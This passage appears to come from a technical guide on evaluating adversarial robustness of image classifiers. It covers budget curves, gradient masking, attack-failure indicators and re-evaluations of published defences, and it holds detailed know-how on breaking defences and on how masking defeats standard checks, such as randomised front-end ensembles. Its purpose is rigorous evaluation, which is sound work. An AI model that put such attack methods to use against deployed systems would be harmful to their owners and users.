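### Why true success never falls

Write B(x, ε) for the set of valid images within distance ε of an image x. Any image within 4/255 of x is also within 8/255 of it, and the same goes for every pair of budgets:

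if ε₁ < ε₂, then B(x, ε₁) ⊆ B(x, ε₂)

If B(x, 4/255) contains an image that the model gets wrong, B(x, 8/255) contains it too. An input that is vulnerable at one budget is therefore vulnerable at every larger one.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express this with a distance for each image. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, or zero if the model already gets x wrong. Then

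robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with r(x) > ε

Raising ε can take images out of this share but cannot put any in. The denominator of the attack success rate does not depend on ε, so the true success rate never falls. The argument works for any distance and any defence, as long as the model stays the same. (Where no distance between inputs is meaningful, as with most attacks on language models, the number of attempts can take the place of ε.)

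A real attack has no such guarantee. PGD at 8/255 runs a new search rather than continuing from the result at 4/255. It may take larger steps, it reaches the edge of the budget at different points, and it can end at a less effective perturbation. Measured attack success can therefore fall as the budget grows, and when it does, the cause is a failure of the search.

### Flat stretches

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to verify that a larger perturbation budget "strictly increases attack success rate", but the derivation shows only that success never falls. When they explain the test, they cite only a decrease as a sign of a flawed attack, so the strict version is best read as a rule of thumb.

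Attack success can be the same at two neighbouring budgets without indicating a problem. With 1,000 test images, the curve moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and there may be no image whose r(x) lies between the two budgets. Success also can't rise once it has reached 100%.

A long plateau can also be real. For example, a model might round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image, and the test images might contain only pure black and pure white pixels. Changing a pixel by less than 0.5 never alters its rounded value, so the classifier still receives the original image, and true attack success is zero at every ℓ∞ budget below 0.5. Just above 0.5, the attacker can flip any pixel, and success jumps.

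MNIST digits come close to this case, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) cites an attack success rate of only 13% on MNIST against this kind of rounding alone.

Masked gradients produce flat curves too. On the staircase defence, PGD stays at 0.42 whatever the budget, so its success rate is zero throughout. To tell a real plateau from a stuck search, the evaluator needs to predict from how the defence works where the plateau should end. With black-and-white rounding, the success rate should jump at a budget of 0.5. Plain PGD would miss that jump, so the evaluator would have to look for it with BPDA or a gradient-free attack.

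### The two ends of the curve

At ε = 0 the attacker can submit only the original image, so robust accuracy must equal clean accuracy and attack success must be zero. If the two accuracies differ, the evaluator has probably made a bookkeeping mistake, such as preprocessing the images differently in the two runs.

Clean accuracy and the start of the budget curve should be compared on the same inputs. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested a small simulated quantum classifier that detects tampering with power-grid measurements. Its clean accuracy was 71.8%, but its budget curve began at 72.5%. The figures differed because they measured clean accuracy on 60 test cases per run and attacked only 20 of them, so the gap was not an error.

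The other end of the curve comes from a uniformly grey picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every possible value is within 0.5 of the middle. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn any test image into the same grey rectangle. The model has to give that rectangle some label, say "frog". The attack then succeeds on every image that does not show a frog. With K classes of equal size,

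robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 ≤ 1/K

For CIFAR-10 the ceiling is 10%. If the classes differ in size, it is the share of the largest class. For ordinary 8-bit images the budget has to be 128/255, because half of 255 is not a whole number. Picking labels at random doesn't raise the ceiling, because the probabilities of the labels add up to one and the expected accuracy on the grey picture is still 1/K. The paper on Sabre, a defence that processes images before classifying them, nevertheless reported accuracy above the ceiling, about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5.

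*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) draws the stronger conclusion that a network without masked gradients should have 0% accuracy at this budget, since a grey image makes classification impossible. The grey image alone does not establish that, because the model still classifies the frogs correctly. To reach 0%, the attacker also needs to turn the frogs into an image that the model labels differently. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every model that gives at least two different labels has 0% robust accuracy. A model that answers "frog" to everything keeps its 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every budget, so its curve is flat.

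Except on such constant models, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it can replace the input with a real example of another class. An unbounded attack that fails is faulty, whatever the defence. PGD fails this test on the staircase because it does not move even without a limit. When an unbounded attack works, its success rate carries no information about the model, and Carlini and colleagues recommend instead reporting the mean or median distance the attack needed.

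For the ℓ2 distance, the grey picture is at most 0.5·√n away from an image with n values, which is 27.7 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for MNIST. Real data can give a tighter limit. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. If the model labels those other images correctly, each of them is technically an adversarial example, so a claimed median r(x) above 9 is not credible.

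Accuracy should be very low well before the perturbation budget reaches these limits. The budget at which this happens depends on the dataset. An ℓ∞ change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read an MNIST digit after a change of 0.3.

### Drawing the curve

The check is only valid if nothing changes between the points except the attacker's budget.

1. Fix the model and the list of test images, and use both at every budget.
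2. Choose budgets that start at zero, pass through the claimed one and continue until the attack always succeeds. For a CIFAR-10 claim at 8/255, a reasonable set is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, all divided by 255.
3. Run the attack from scratch at each budget, without reusing anything it found at another.
4. Give it enough steps, and large enough ones, to use the whole of each budget.
5. Save the result for every image as well as the total.
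6. Plot the curve and investigate any fall, any unexplained plateau and any failure to reach 100%.

The first rule is easy to break without noticing, because some defences take ε as a setting. After Carlini broke the first version of Sabre, its authors released code that rounds pixels to one decimal place when ε is below 0.08, and to black or white from 0.08 upwards. On MNIST, Carlini could always defeat the one-decimal rounding but succeeded only 21% of the time against the black-or-white rounding. Robust accuracy could therefore genuinely rise as ε passes 0.08, because the points on either side belong to different models.

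The remedy is to fix the defence's setting at the value used for the claimed budget and vary only the attacker's budget. A real defender also has to choose one setting in advance, without knowing the attacker's budget. Researchers make the same mistake when they train a separate model for each ε, test each one at its own budget and join the results into one curve.

#### Comparing defences

Budget curves can also be used to compare defences. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed them as a replacement for measurements at a single threshold, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) found a case where a single threshold misleads. It attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, TRADES and PGD-AT, with a close relative of PGD. At a budget of 8/255, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy and PGD-AT had 48.3%. The median perturbation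 needed to fool TRADES was also larger, at 0.037 compared with 0.030. But at a budget of 0.15, PGD-AT was more accurate.

Scionis and colleagues looked for such reversals in 30 defended models. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. How much a reversal matters depends on the budget at which it happens. A budget of 0.15 is close to the level at which CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable, so PGD-AT's lead at that budget has little practical value.

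The area under an accuracy curve summarises the curve in one number. For attacks on the same model, a smaller area means a stronger attack, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* explains. Scionis and colleagues also use the area to rank defences, and they suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries per image already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a researcher can reject the new defence, because further queries can only lower its curve. This assumes that the established defence's curve is accurate. If that defence masks its gradients, it may be the weaker of the two.

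### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD against a deterministic model on 1,000 images. Clean accuracy is 90%, and robust accuracy is 61% at a budget of 4/255 and 66% at 8/255. Among the 900 images the model classifies correctly without an attack, the attack success rate therefore falls from 32% (290/900) to 27% (240/900) at the larger budget.

At 4/255 the evaluator has 390 images that the model gets wrong, including the 100 it misclassified before any attack. All 390 are also allowed at 8/255, yet the run at 8/255 produced only 340 wrong answers. That run therefore missed at least 50 vulnerable images, and true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 61%.

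The saved per-image results may show that the problem is worse. If the run at 8/255 broke 300 of the original 390 images and 40 new ones, it missed the other 90, and 430 images are known to be vulnerable. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 57%.

Sampling error cannot explain the five-point difference, because the evaluator used the same images at each budget and the rule that success never falls applies to each image individually. If the evaluator had drawn a fresh sample of 1,000 images for each budget, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and sampling error could just about explain it. With the same images, even one that breaks at 4/255 and survives at 8/255 proves that the search failed. The attack's random starting points might explain why it missed the adversarial example, but the example still exists.

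#### Randomised models

A randomised model can give the same image different labels, so an image's true robustness at budget ε is the lowest probability of a correct answer anywhere in B(x, ε). That probability cannot rise with ε either, but an evaluator who records one answer per image gets only a noisy measurement of it.

In the noisiest case, each of the 1,000 answers is a coin flip. The number of correct answers at one budget would then have a standard deviation of about 16, and the difference between the counts at two budgets would have a standard deviation of about 22. A rise of 50 correct answers would be just over two standard deviations, which is suspicious but not proof.

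The evaluator can reduce this noise by submitting each final image many times and averaging the results. Fixing all the defence's random choices removes the noise completely, so the exact check applies again. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing them anyway, because an attack that fails even without randomness is probably not working. They suggest gradually restoring the randomness once the attack succeeds, and checking that the success rate begins to fall.

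### Step size and reach

Misleading curves often come from attacks whose steps are too few or too small to use the full budget. Ten steps of 1/255 from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 10/255. If an evaluator keeps these steps and sets ε to 16/255 or 32/255, the attack is identical to the one at 10/255, because no pixel reaches the edge of the budget and the projection changes nothing. The curve is flat from 10/255 onwards, and the accuracy reported for 32/255 is really the accuracy for 10/255. An "unbounded" attack with these settings also changes each pixel by at most 10/255.

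A random starting point can hide the problem. If PGD starts anywhere within 32/255 of the image, its perturbations can be that large, but ten steps still move each pixel by only 10/255. Most of the change is then leftover noise from the random start. A pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the budget needs to travel 2ε to get to the other side, so a sensible minimum is

number of steps × step size ≥ 2ε

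Many researchers meet this condition by making the step size proportional to the budget. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues describe 20 steps of 0.15ε for white-box attacks, for a total of 3ε. Friedewald and colleagues used ten steps of 0.25ε, for a total of 2.5ε.

Scaling the step size in proportion to ε ensures that the attack can use the full budget, but the steps become coarse when ε is large. With twenty steps of 0.15ε, each step is 1.2/255 when ε is 8/255 and 9.6/255 when ε is 64/255. An attack that converges at the claimed budget may not converge at one eight times as large, so the evaluator should repeat the iteration-doubling test at several points on the curve.

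Steps can also be too long, and FGSM's single step is the extreme case. Suppose a model misclassifies an image when it is moved between 3/255 and 6/255 in the gradient's direction, but classifies it correctly again at 8/255. FGSM will succeed at a budget of 4/255 and fail at 8/255.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found this behaviour in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through the training data, the network's accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose while its accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The network had developed a new decision boundary along the direction of the FGSM step, and small FGSM perturbations fooled it more effectively than large ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same distortion, in which a model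 seems to withstand the largest perturbation but fails against a smaller one.

FGSM's success rate against such a network can fall as the budget grows, even though PGD, with its smaller steps, can find the adversarial examples that FGSM overshoots.

### Curves that cannot fall

The check works only if the evaluator's method allows the curve to fall. Several popular methods do not.

Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model and return its size, d(x), for each image. The evaluator then computes robust accuracy at any ε by counting the images with d(x) > ε. One run per image yields the whole curve, which is why Carlini and colleagues and Dong and colleagues describe the method as efficient. But accuracy computed this way can never rise as ε grows, whatever the values of d(x), so even an attack that returned random numbers would produce a plausible-looking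 curve.

The far end of such a curve can still reveal a problem, because a search that finds no adversarial example returns no distance and leaves the curve above zero. This check doesn't work for attacks that start from an image the model already misclassifies. The Boundary Attack, for instance, starts from such an image and moves it towards the original. Dong and colleagues start it from random pixel values. Because the attack has an adversarial example from the start, its success rate reaches 100% however badly it does afterwards.

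Binary search can also hide a fall in attack success. Evaluators often use it to find the smallest ε at which PGD fools the model on a given image. Suppose PGD would succeed at 2/255, fail at 4/255 and succeed from 5/255 upwards. A binary search between 0 and 16/255 succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, then succeeds at 6/255 and 5/255. It records 5/255 and never tests 2/255. The resulting curve looks sound but overstates the model's robustness on that image. For FGSM, Dong and colleagues run a line search before the binary search, and the line search can catch the early success if it tries enough budgets.

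The last of these methods is to carry results over. Since a perturbation that works at 4/255 is legal at 8/255, the evaluator may count it there too. This is perfectly legitimate, and it gives a lower and therefore better upper bound on robust accuracy. In the invented example it replaces the impossible 66% with 57%:

| Budget | Robust accuracy, separate runs | Robust accuracy, results carried over |
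|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2/255 | 76% | 76% |
| 4/255 | 61% | 61% |
| 8/255 | 66% | 57% |
| 16/255 | 41% | 38% |
| 32/255 | 12% | 11% |
| 128/255 | 0% | 0% |

A reader who saw only the last column would find nothing wrong. The 57% is a valid upper bound, but the attack that produced it did worse at 8/255 than at 4/255, so a repaired attack would probably lower it.

Evaluators should therefore report both columns. Robustness claims should use the carried-over figures, while the separate runs show whether the attack was working. For a randomised defence, evaluators should retest each old perturbation before carrying it over, because its first success may have been luck.

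Friedewald and colleagues published both kinds of result. Their main curve, which carries over the strongest perturbation from smaller budgets, falls smoothly from 72.5% to 6.5%. They also kept the separate PGD runs for one test case in each of 40 model evaluations. In five of the 40, the loss that PGD reached went down at some larger budget, which only the separate runs could show. One of their four tests for gradient masking required the loss to rise steadily with the budget, but they applied it to the carried-over results, which could not have failed it.

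### How little a pass proves

Almost any attack succeeds more often with a larger budget, even one that uses no information about the model. In the earlier staircase defence example, an input of 0.42 becomes "cat" when raised above 0.5. An attacker who submits a single random value within ε of 0.42 succeeds with probability (ε − 0.08)/(2ε), which is 10% at a budget of 0.1, 30% at 0.2 and 40% at 0.4. The curve rises as it should, although a competent attack would succeed every time at all three budgets.

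Attacks on real defences behave similarly. *DRIFT* (2025) reports testing an image defence with a PGD attack that ignored the defence. Accuracy fell steadily, from 76.13% at 2/255 to 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255, so even this attack passed the check. The paper warns that such figures are only an upper bound and can overestimate security, and it uses adaptive attacks as a stricter test.

Reaching 100% success at the largest budgets is stronger evidence, since it rules out an attack that makes no progress at all. But success is also easiest there. At a budget of 128/255 an attacker can erase the image, and even poor gradients may be good enough. The claim usually concerns a budget around 8/255, where misclassified inputs are much harder to find. Unbounded attacks have appeared to work properly on a defence that was in fact broken.

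Some papers nevertheless treat a good curve as proof that a model does not mask its gradients. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy under seven-step PGD falls to zero as the budget grows, and the paper takes this to indicate "the absence of gradient masking". Its evidence also includes a wide range of other attacks, and AutoAttack produced the lowest accuracy.

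Scionis and colleagues are more cautious about their own curves, which combine several minimum-distance attacks. All the attacks in their collection follow gradients, and they say the collection cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks for all five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues and finds none. Accuracy under 40-step PGD is 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255, and it drops to zero when the budget is effectively unlimited. The paper concludes that its method does not use gradient masking. That may be true, but Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their signs might not identify every case. The paper also reports that AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.43%, so the PGD result overstated the model's robustness by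 more than five percentage points even though none of the warning signs appeared.

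## Finding out why an attack fails

An attacker can benefit from a larger budget, more steps, more knowledge of the model or a better search method. An attack with one of these advantages should succeed at least as often as an otherwise identical attack without it. If it doesn't, the advantage that failed to help often indicates what is wrong with the attack.

### Orderings between attackers

The best attack available to a more powerful attacker must do at least as well as the best attack available to a weaker one, because the more powerful attacker can use the weaker one's attack. An attacker allowed 100 steps can take one large step and stop. One who knows the whole model can ignore that knowledge and only send queries, and one who can compute gradients can submit random perturbations instead. As with budgets, the rule applies to the best possible attacks, which may not be the ones the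 evaluator runs. PGD can do worse than FGSM, for example, because it doesn't try FGSM's step before taking its own.

When a one-step attack outperforms an iterative one, Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that the iterative attack is stuck at a local optimum. For example, the loss might rise until the perturbation reaches 2/255, dip, and then climb much higher towards 8/255. PGD with steps of 1/255 would hover around the first, smaller peak, while FGSM would jump over the dip. Larger early steps or several random starting points can get PGD past that peak. The evaluator can check for this problem by plotting the loss at every step for a single image.

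Gradient-free attacks test whether a model's gradients are useful to an attacker. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, changes random squares of pixels and keeps the changes that help. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at pairs of nearby points. If either attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, the model's gradients are probably a poor guide for PGD. Athalye and colleagues also suggest a cruder check, which is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed.

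An attacker who accepts any wrong label also has an easier task than one who needs a particular label, but with the usual loss the first attacker can do worse. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that had no defence. Ordinary PGD at a budget of 4/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 6.26%. They then attacked the images it still classified correctly, aiming for each image's second most likely label, and accuracy fell to 0.10%. Such networks often have the large logits described earlier, which make the usual loss nearly zero and its gradient inaccurate.

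#### Comparing image by image

Comparing attacks image by image can reveal failures that comparing their totals would miss. Suppose PGD breaks 60 of 100 images and Square Attack breaks 45. The totals are in the expected order, but 12 of the 45 are images on which PGD failed. PGD therefore missed at least 12 adversarial examples, and robust accuracy is at most 28%, not 40%. The 12 images may also have something in common that explains the failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes a flag in the RobustBench ranking that marks an evaluation as suspect when Square Attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. The flag would miss this case because it compares totals.

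A black-box attack also has to be reasonably strong for its doing worse than a gradient attack to be evidence against gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA on several kinds of classifier and concludes that nearly all are free of gradient masking, because SPSA does worse. But SPSA mostly used only 16 samples to estimate each gradient on 784-pixel images, so it would do worse than PGD even if PGD were working poorly, although it did expose masking in one type of model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) makes a better comparison, using Square Attack at AutoAttack's standard strength and finding it weaker than all three of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

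### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | The search is caught on a small peak near the image | Take larger early steps; restart from random points |
| Queries or random noise break images that PGD misses | The gradients point the wrong way | Study those images; try BPDA or another loss |
| The gradient is exactly zero, or the code returns an error | The model has a rounding step, or its probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1 | Use BPDA, or a loss computed from the logits |
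| The loss jumps when the image barely changes | The model is random, or its loss surface is jagged | Use EOT, or average gradients over nearby points |
| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | The code keeps only the last step | Keep the best image found |
| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | There are too few steps, or they are too small | Take more or larger steps |
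| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the gradient and the loss |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | The search is trapped in a flat region | Change the loss |

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the last six symptoms in the table into automated tests, which they call indicators of attack failure. Each indicator gives a yes-or-no result for a given image.

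Two of them come before the attack, on ten randomly chosen images. The *unavailable gradients* indicator fires if the gradient is zero everywhere or if computing it causes an error. The *unstable predictions* indicator measures how much the loss varies very close to the image. The evaluator draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and computes

V = average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| over the 100 points, capped at 1

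where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at the i-th point. The indicator fires if V is at least 10%. For example, if the loss at the image is 2.0 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 15%. If either indicator fires on even one of the ten images, the evaluator applies BPDA or EOT before going on, since a full run would be a waste of time.

The evaluator then attacks all the images and checks three more indicators. *Silent success* fires if the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned an image that the model classifies correctly. *Incomplete optimisation* asks whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. Pintor and colleagues write the attack so that it lowers a loss instead of raising one. If b(t) is the lowest loss reached by step t of an n-step attack, then

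D = (b(n − 10) − b(n)) / (b(0) − b(n))

is the share of all progress that came in the last ten steps, and the indicator fires if D is at least 1%. An attack that lowers the loss from 10 to 2 in 100 steps, and had reached 2.4 after 90, has a D of 0.4/8, or 5%. *Transfer failure* fires if the final image fools the simplified model that the attack used but not the real, defended one.

The evaluator fixes the problems these three indicators revealed, then repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator fires, the evaluator checks the last one, *unconstrained attack failure*, by removing the limit on the perturbation for ten images. This indicator fires if the attack fails on any of them. The repairs for transfer failure and unconstrained attack failure require a new loss or a better substitute for the defence, and Pintor and colleagues did not find a way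 to automate either repair.

Pintor and colleagues set the two thresholds by looking at the nine models in their own experiment. Their appendix shows that V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on two of the models and no more than about 0.03 on the rest, so any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated the two groups. Other defences might not separate so clearly. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole attack, so if it makes any progress, D is 100% and the indicator fires.

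### Seven defences and two controls

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 images for each, and on two controls whose evaluations they considered sound. PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on an ordinary network and 48% on an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired on either control.

The original evaluation of each of the seven defences triggered at least one indicator. The table gives accuracy under the original attack, the two versions of Auto-PGD from AutoAttack, and Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack. Croce and Hein designed the "ratio loss" to cope with very large logits.

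| Defence | Main indicators that fired | Original attack | Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
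| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

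Defensive distillation trains a network in a way that makes its output probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, which leaves the ordinary loss with no usable gradient. The repair was to compute the loss from the logits, and accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. The two measurements V and D were both zero for this defence, because the loss was flat and the attack never moved. An evaluator who had checked only for instability and convergence would have seen nothing wrong. (The paper gives the budget for its MNIST models as 0.5, and its appendix gives 0.3 for this one. At 0.5, the grey-picture limit would have ruled out 95% without any attack.)

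The silent success indicator fired for 23% of the images on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence whose loss jumps between tiny plateaus. Returning the best image the attack found, instead of the last one, would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44%. Pintor and colleagues found the same bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. They fixed it, averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points and ran the attack for longer, which lowered the accuracy to 9%. The indicators for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained attack failure still fired on some images, a sign that 9% was too high. An earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already shown this.

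The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it. Its original evaluation used DeepFool to attack the network without the compression, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and an image that only just crosses the decision boundary may cross back after compression. Pintor and colleagues added a layer to the defence that makes the gradients misleading, then attacked this version with PGD, using BPDA for both the compression and the added layer. They set PGD to aim for high confidence in the wrong label, and accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

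Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so it needed no help to defeat the defence that had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. Against the other defences, its success depended on the loss. The ordinary loss failed against distillation, and the ratio loss failed against the detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The ratio loss also did badly against deep neural rejection, whose scores for an unfamiliar image tend to be nearly equal, so the denominator of the loss is close to zero. Even with the better loss for each defence, accuracy under attack was still 28% for k-Winners-Take-All, 12% for the random transformations and 51% for JPEG compression. An evaluator who saw only these numbers might think that the defences partly worked.

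#### Alarms on ordinary and robust networks

Some of the same faults occur in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One of them, a small ResNet-20, had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test images. Under Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, it kept 100% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, where an attacker can replace the whole image. A loss based on the logits reduced that accuracy to 0%.

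The cause was rounding. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p lists the model's probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the other. For one image the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, so p exactly equalled y and every gradient further back in the network was also zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* presents this as the first such finding in undefended classifiers, but Lee and Chandrakasan had described the problem in ordinary networks five years earlier.

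Alarms can be hard to interpret when a defence may really be robust. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size against six well-regarded robust classifiers, and it failed on at least two of the ten images for each. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack that fails without a limit is certainly faulty, but the attack limited to 8/255 is a different search and may have missed little or nothing. The alarm is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the published accuracy is wrong unless some attack then lowers it.

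### Masking without a non-differentiable part

Gradient masking is easiest to spot when it comes from a rounding step or a compression algorithm, because an evaluator can find either by reading the code. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced equally severe masking without using either. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, at a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data.

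The classifier with the front end was as accurate on clean images as the original, and 50 steps of PGD hardly affected it. AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with the front end from 91% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 28% on ImageNet. But even these attacks missed many adversarial examples. Accuracy collapsed when Boytsov and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the front end, which barely changes an image. A plausible explanation is that such brief training could defeat PGD more easily by spoiling the gradients than by removing the adversarial examples.

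Square Attack revealed the masking because it succeeded on almost every image where PGD failed. Boytsov and colleagues then found that they could defeat this check too, simply by training three such models and having the defence choose one at random for every query. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
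|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| With front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ordinary classifiers, chosen at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice stops Square Attack. Square Attack keeps a change if the model's output improves, but two successive outputs may come from different models, so the comparison is unreliable. The random choice alone doesn't stop PGD, because the three classifiers share an architecture and a perturbation that fools one usually fools the others. When the defence uses both front ends and a random choice, neither attack works, and white-box attacks no longer look weaker than black-box ones.

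The effect was even larger when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. On 500 images, the random ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack, while the best model on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. AutoAttack warns users when it detects a randomised model and suggests its randomised version, but that version contains only gradient attacks, so users who follow the advice lose Square Attack.

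The budget check still worked in this study. Accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero at a budget of 1. The indicator for unconstrained attack failure tests for the same thing, so it would probably have been triggered. The unavailable gradients indicator would probably not have been triggered, since Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults and found none.

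### Re-evaluations and newer tools

Masking still occurs in new defences. One called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) diagnosed the masking by plotting the loss on a grid around an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was covered in spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices removed the spikes but left one broad dip that could still trap a search. Averaging over many random draws also removed most of the roughness.

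The plots showed why accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 61.8% under AutoAttack. PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then made their adversarial examples on a version of the defence with a simpler rule for combining predictions, added EOT, and tuned the loss and the number of steps. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

Their first version of the attack had the opposite fault and succeeded too easily. It ran in several stages and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so k stages could change a pixel by k × 8/255. The defence's author found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images to disk and checking them with a separate script that contains only the original data and the defence. The script would also reveal silent success if it tested every image along the attack's path.

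Attacks have also ranked in the reverse of the expected order against defences that clean images with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise in many small steps). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases where AutoAttack's standard version did better than its randomised version, which should be stronger against these defences because it averages over the noise. Earlier evaluations had often approximated the gradient to save memory. With exact gradients and EOT, two of these defences, DiffPure and GDMP, did worse than originally claimed. A 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, summarised in Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026), reached a similar conclusion.

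Auto-ART itself is an open-source testing tool that screens a model for masking before it runs any expensive attacks. One of its measures, the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), estimates how much an attack could still gain. If g is the gradient at the attack's final image x′, then

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. It is the extra loss that the gradient promises if every pixel moves to the best edge of its budget. A large value means that the attack stopped too early or that its gradients keep changing direction. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), which studies a form of adversarial training that sometimes masks gradients by accident, FOSC changed sharply in the same training pass in which masking appeared. Accuracy under ten-step PGD hardly moved. But FOSC is zero whenever the gradient is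 zero, so it would miss the staircase defence from earlier.

Talluri reports that the screening correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed, which an evaluator needs to know when a model isn't flagged.

*DRIFT* uses a different check, which compares the slope that the gradient predicts with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in a random direction v:

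v · ∇L should be close to (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

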